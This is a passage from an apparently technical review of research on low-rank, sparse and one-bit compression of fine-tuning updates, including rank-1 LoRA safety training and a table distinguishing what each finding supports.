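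Tang and colleagues explain this by a first-order estimate of the loss, but that cannot be the whole explanation. With k = 1.1, the estimate predicts a lower loss, yet accuracy dropped to 0.15%. The changes were probably too large for a linear estimate and may have damaged the model generally. Still, the experiment shows that an ability can survive random errors throughout an update but be lost after a mild, coordinated change to all the update's entries. Safety training could therefore be fragile without depending on a small critical region.

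### Learning to refuse with rank one

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* provides the clearest safety example of restricted training. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusals produced updates with stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Rank-1 LoRA on the MLP matrices made the model about as safe and preserved much more of its reasoning ability. The result also held for two smaller reasoning models, on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

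The paper calls the stable ranks of the full updates high. They are high compared with 1, but low compared with the stable rank of about 1,280 that a random square matrix of this model's width, 5,120, would have. Compared with such a matrix, the full updates were already very concentrated, and rank-1 training still needed far fewer directions than they did.

"Rank 1" here means one direction in each trained matrix, so the whole model is still updated in many directions. The smallest successful setup trained one of the three MLP matrices in each of 16 middle layers, out of 48 layers, for a total of 16 directions and about 300,000 trainable parameters. The same setup in early or late layers gave a worse trade-off between safety and reasoning, which suggests that the middle layers are a good place to train but doesn't show that full fine-tuning puts the behaviour there.

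The paper's experiments show that a low-rank update is enough to teach these models to refuse. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that safety alignment is inherently low-rank, because the fully fine-tuned model may rely on more than one direction per matrix.

In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, LoRA no longer improved safety without harming other tasks, even at rank 1. The paper's theoretical explanation is that reasoning has a higher intrinsic dimension than instruction following, and so tolerates a LoRA rank larger than the new task needs. But the instruction model was also much smaller than the others, so the comparison does not show whether the cause was intrinsic dimension or model size.

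### When any subset will do

A small set of trainable parameters can work well even when it is chosen at random. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, froze one of the two LoRA matrices and trained only selected entries of the other. They selected the entries at random or by their gradients before training. In supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, the selection method hardly mattered. With 50,000 trainable entries, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 61.6% on seven tests with random entries and about 62% with gradient-selected ones, compared with 62.4% for ordinary LoRA.

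In reinforcement learning, it mattered which entries were trained. With 10,000 trainable entries, the same model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9.5% to only 9.8% with random entries, but to 64.2% with chosen ones. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this difference from supervised fine-tuning to how well the gradients agree across training steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the average cosine between gradients at different steps was 0.76, so almost any entry was updated in a consistent direction. In reinforcement learning it was 0.04, and the updates to most entries cancelled out.

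Random subsets succeeded in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, but each contained 1% of a model's weights, or about five million. The number of trainable weights may therefore explain the disagreement, although Sehanobish and Lovering found that larger random subsets did not help in their setup.

To test whether a trained adapter depends on particular entries, they also trained an ordinary LoRA adapter with reinforcement learning and then zeroed its entries, either at random or starting with those that scored highest. Zeroing high-scoring entries reduced accuracy faster in all four combinations of model and task. The largest effect was 12.2 percentage points, in a model where the whole adapter improved accuracy by 21.6 points. This is evidence that the trained adapter relies more on those entries than on random ones, which the success of restricted training could not have shown.

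### A measured rank that misleads

The rank of a full update could guide the choice of LoRA rank if it showed how many directions a behaviour needs. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) tested this on a 31-million-parameter model trained entirely on artificial facts. They changed some of the facts by full fine-tuning and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of each update, out of a maximum of 256, then made the same changes with LoRA.

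The rank of a full fine-tuning update is not a reliable guide to the rank needed to make the same change. Full fine-tuning used fewer than 40 directions to change one fact, and LoRA with rank 32 could also do it. Changing ten facts to the same new answer produced full updates of much higher rank, but LoRA with rank 32 still succeeded. Changing ten facts to ten different new answers needed a LoRA rank of at least 64.

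The measured rank was even less helpful for choosing a LoRA rank when Iofinova and Alistarh trained only some of the model's six layers. For the larger changes, training fewer layers lowered the rank of the full updates, in some cases by a factor of ten. With LoRA, however, training fewer layers generally required a higher rank. Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that many updates of different ranks can achieve the same edit.

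A simple change in behaviour didn't guarantee a small update either. The model was trained to forget one kind of fact by giving the same answer to every question of that kind. Its weights changed substantially, and accuracy on the other facts fell to between 70% and 80%, even though it could in principle have kept its stored facts and changed only the final output. The model is tiny and the facts are artificial, so the numbers won't carry over to safety training, but one counterexample is enough to make it unsafe to assume that a simple change in behaviour means a small update.

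### The fewest bits that preserve a behaviour

Rank and sparsity measure compression in the weights. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, instead measure how small an adapter can get before its behaviour suffers. They compress a trained LoRA adapter to various sizes, load it back into the base model and calculate how much of the original improvement remains:

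retained gain = (base loss − compressed loss) / (base loss − original loss).

If the loss on new text is 1.00 for the base model, 0.60 with the original adapter and 0.63 with the compressed one, the retained gain is 0.37/0.40, or 93%. The behavioural rate is the smallest size, in bits per number in the original adapter, at which the compressed adapter retains at least 90% of the gain. To go below one bit, the method deletes some of the adapter's directions and stores the rest at one bit per number. A better compression method could give a lower rate.

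Error in the weights can be a poor guide to how much behaviour a compressed update preserves. David and colleagues compressed an adapter for Mistral-7B to about one bit per number in two ways. The method with the smaller weight error, 0.54 against 0.56, retained only 3% of the gain in mathematics, while the other retained 86%. That first method had deleted whole rows that contributed little to the weight error but mattered for behaviour. Storing layers less precisely did the most harm in the last third of the model, although the updates were about equally large at every depth.

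The base model also affects the rate. For the same mathematics data, the rate was 0.41 bits in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 bits in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A low rate for safety training in one model would therefore not show that safety is simple in general.

### Shrinking and selecting

The rate depended closely on how far one can scale down the whole uncompressed adapter and still keep most of its gain. Suppose an update retains 90% of its gain at 30% of its strength, and one-bit storage reduces its strength to 60%. Keeping half of its directions in one bit then leaves about 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the strength, so the predicted rate is 0.5 bits. Across 42 adapters from five models, this rule had a typical error of 0.068 bits. David and colleagues had already measured those rates when they devised the rule, so it still needs a test on new adapters.

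The rule could explain why compression succeeds even when an update is not concentrated. If training makes an update stronger than the behaviour requires, one can discard much of it and keep the behaviour, for the same reason that one can scale all of it down. Altaf's control, which shrinks the whole update equally, is therefore as important for compression methods as it was for Timber.

Selection can still matter, as an experiment with damaged adapters shows. David and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions that had the correct answers but explanations taken from other questions. This made the model much worse, so they tried to repair it by compression. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, a related test.

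| Update added to the base model | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 71.4% |
| Whole damaged update | 23.8% | 15.5% |
| Whole update, scaled down to the size of its strongest direction | 23.9% | 13.8% |
| Whole update in one bit | 65.1% | 55.0% |
| Strongest direction | 42.8% | 33.8% |
| Strongest direction in one bit | 83.2% | 77.6% |
| Random rank-1 projection | 80.1% | 72.1% |

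Applying the strongest direction in one-bit form made the model better than the base on both tests, so the direction contained something useful. At full precision, the same direction made the model far worse than the base, but scaling it down recovered most of the one-bit version's accuracy. Rank-one reconstructions of reinforcement learning updates instead needed the strongest direction scaled up. In both cases, testing a direction at only one strength could misrepresent its effect.

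David and colleagues also count the random projection as a recovery, but it scored only 2.5 points above the base model on one test and 0.7 on the other. Deleting the damaged update entirely would give about the base model's score, so most of this recovery could come from removing the damage. Scaling the whole update down to the size of its strongest direction did not help, so a reduction of that size cannot explain the other gains. These experiments concern mathematics, and repeating them on a safety adapter would require measuring refusals as well as loss.

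The table below separates what each result in this section supports from the stronger claim that people might draw from it.

| Finding | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep their abilities after random dropping of 90% of the update (Yu and colleagues) | Many entries share the effect | The effect is spread over many directions or layers |
| Dropping the smallest entries of a large update does less harm than dropping random ones (Deng and colleagues) | Some entries matter more than others | A few entries carry the behaviour |
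| One-bit updates work nearly as well as the originals (Tang and colleagues) | The behaviour doesn't need the exact size of each entry | The behaviour is robust to every small change |
| Rank-1 LoRA teaches reasoning models to refuse (*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*) | A low-rank update is sufficient in those models | Refusals learned by full fine-tuning depend on one direction per matrix |
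| Zeroing high-scoring adapter entries does more harm than zeroing random ones (Sehanobish and Lovering) | The trained adapter relies more on those entries | The other entries are unnecessary |
| Full updates and LoRA need different ranks for the same edit (Iofinova and Alistarh) | Updates of different ranks can produce the same behaviour | The rank of a full update is the number of directions the behaviour needs |
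| The behavioural rate follows how far an adapter can shrink (David and colleagues) | Compressible adapters are often stronger than they need to be | The parts that survive compression are where the behaviour is located |
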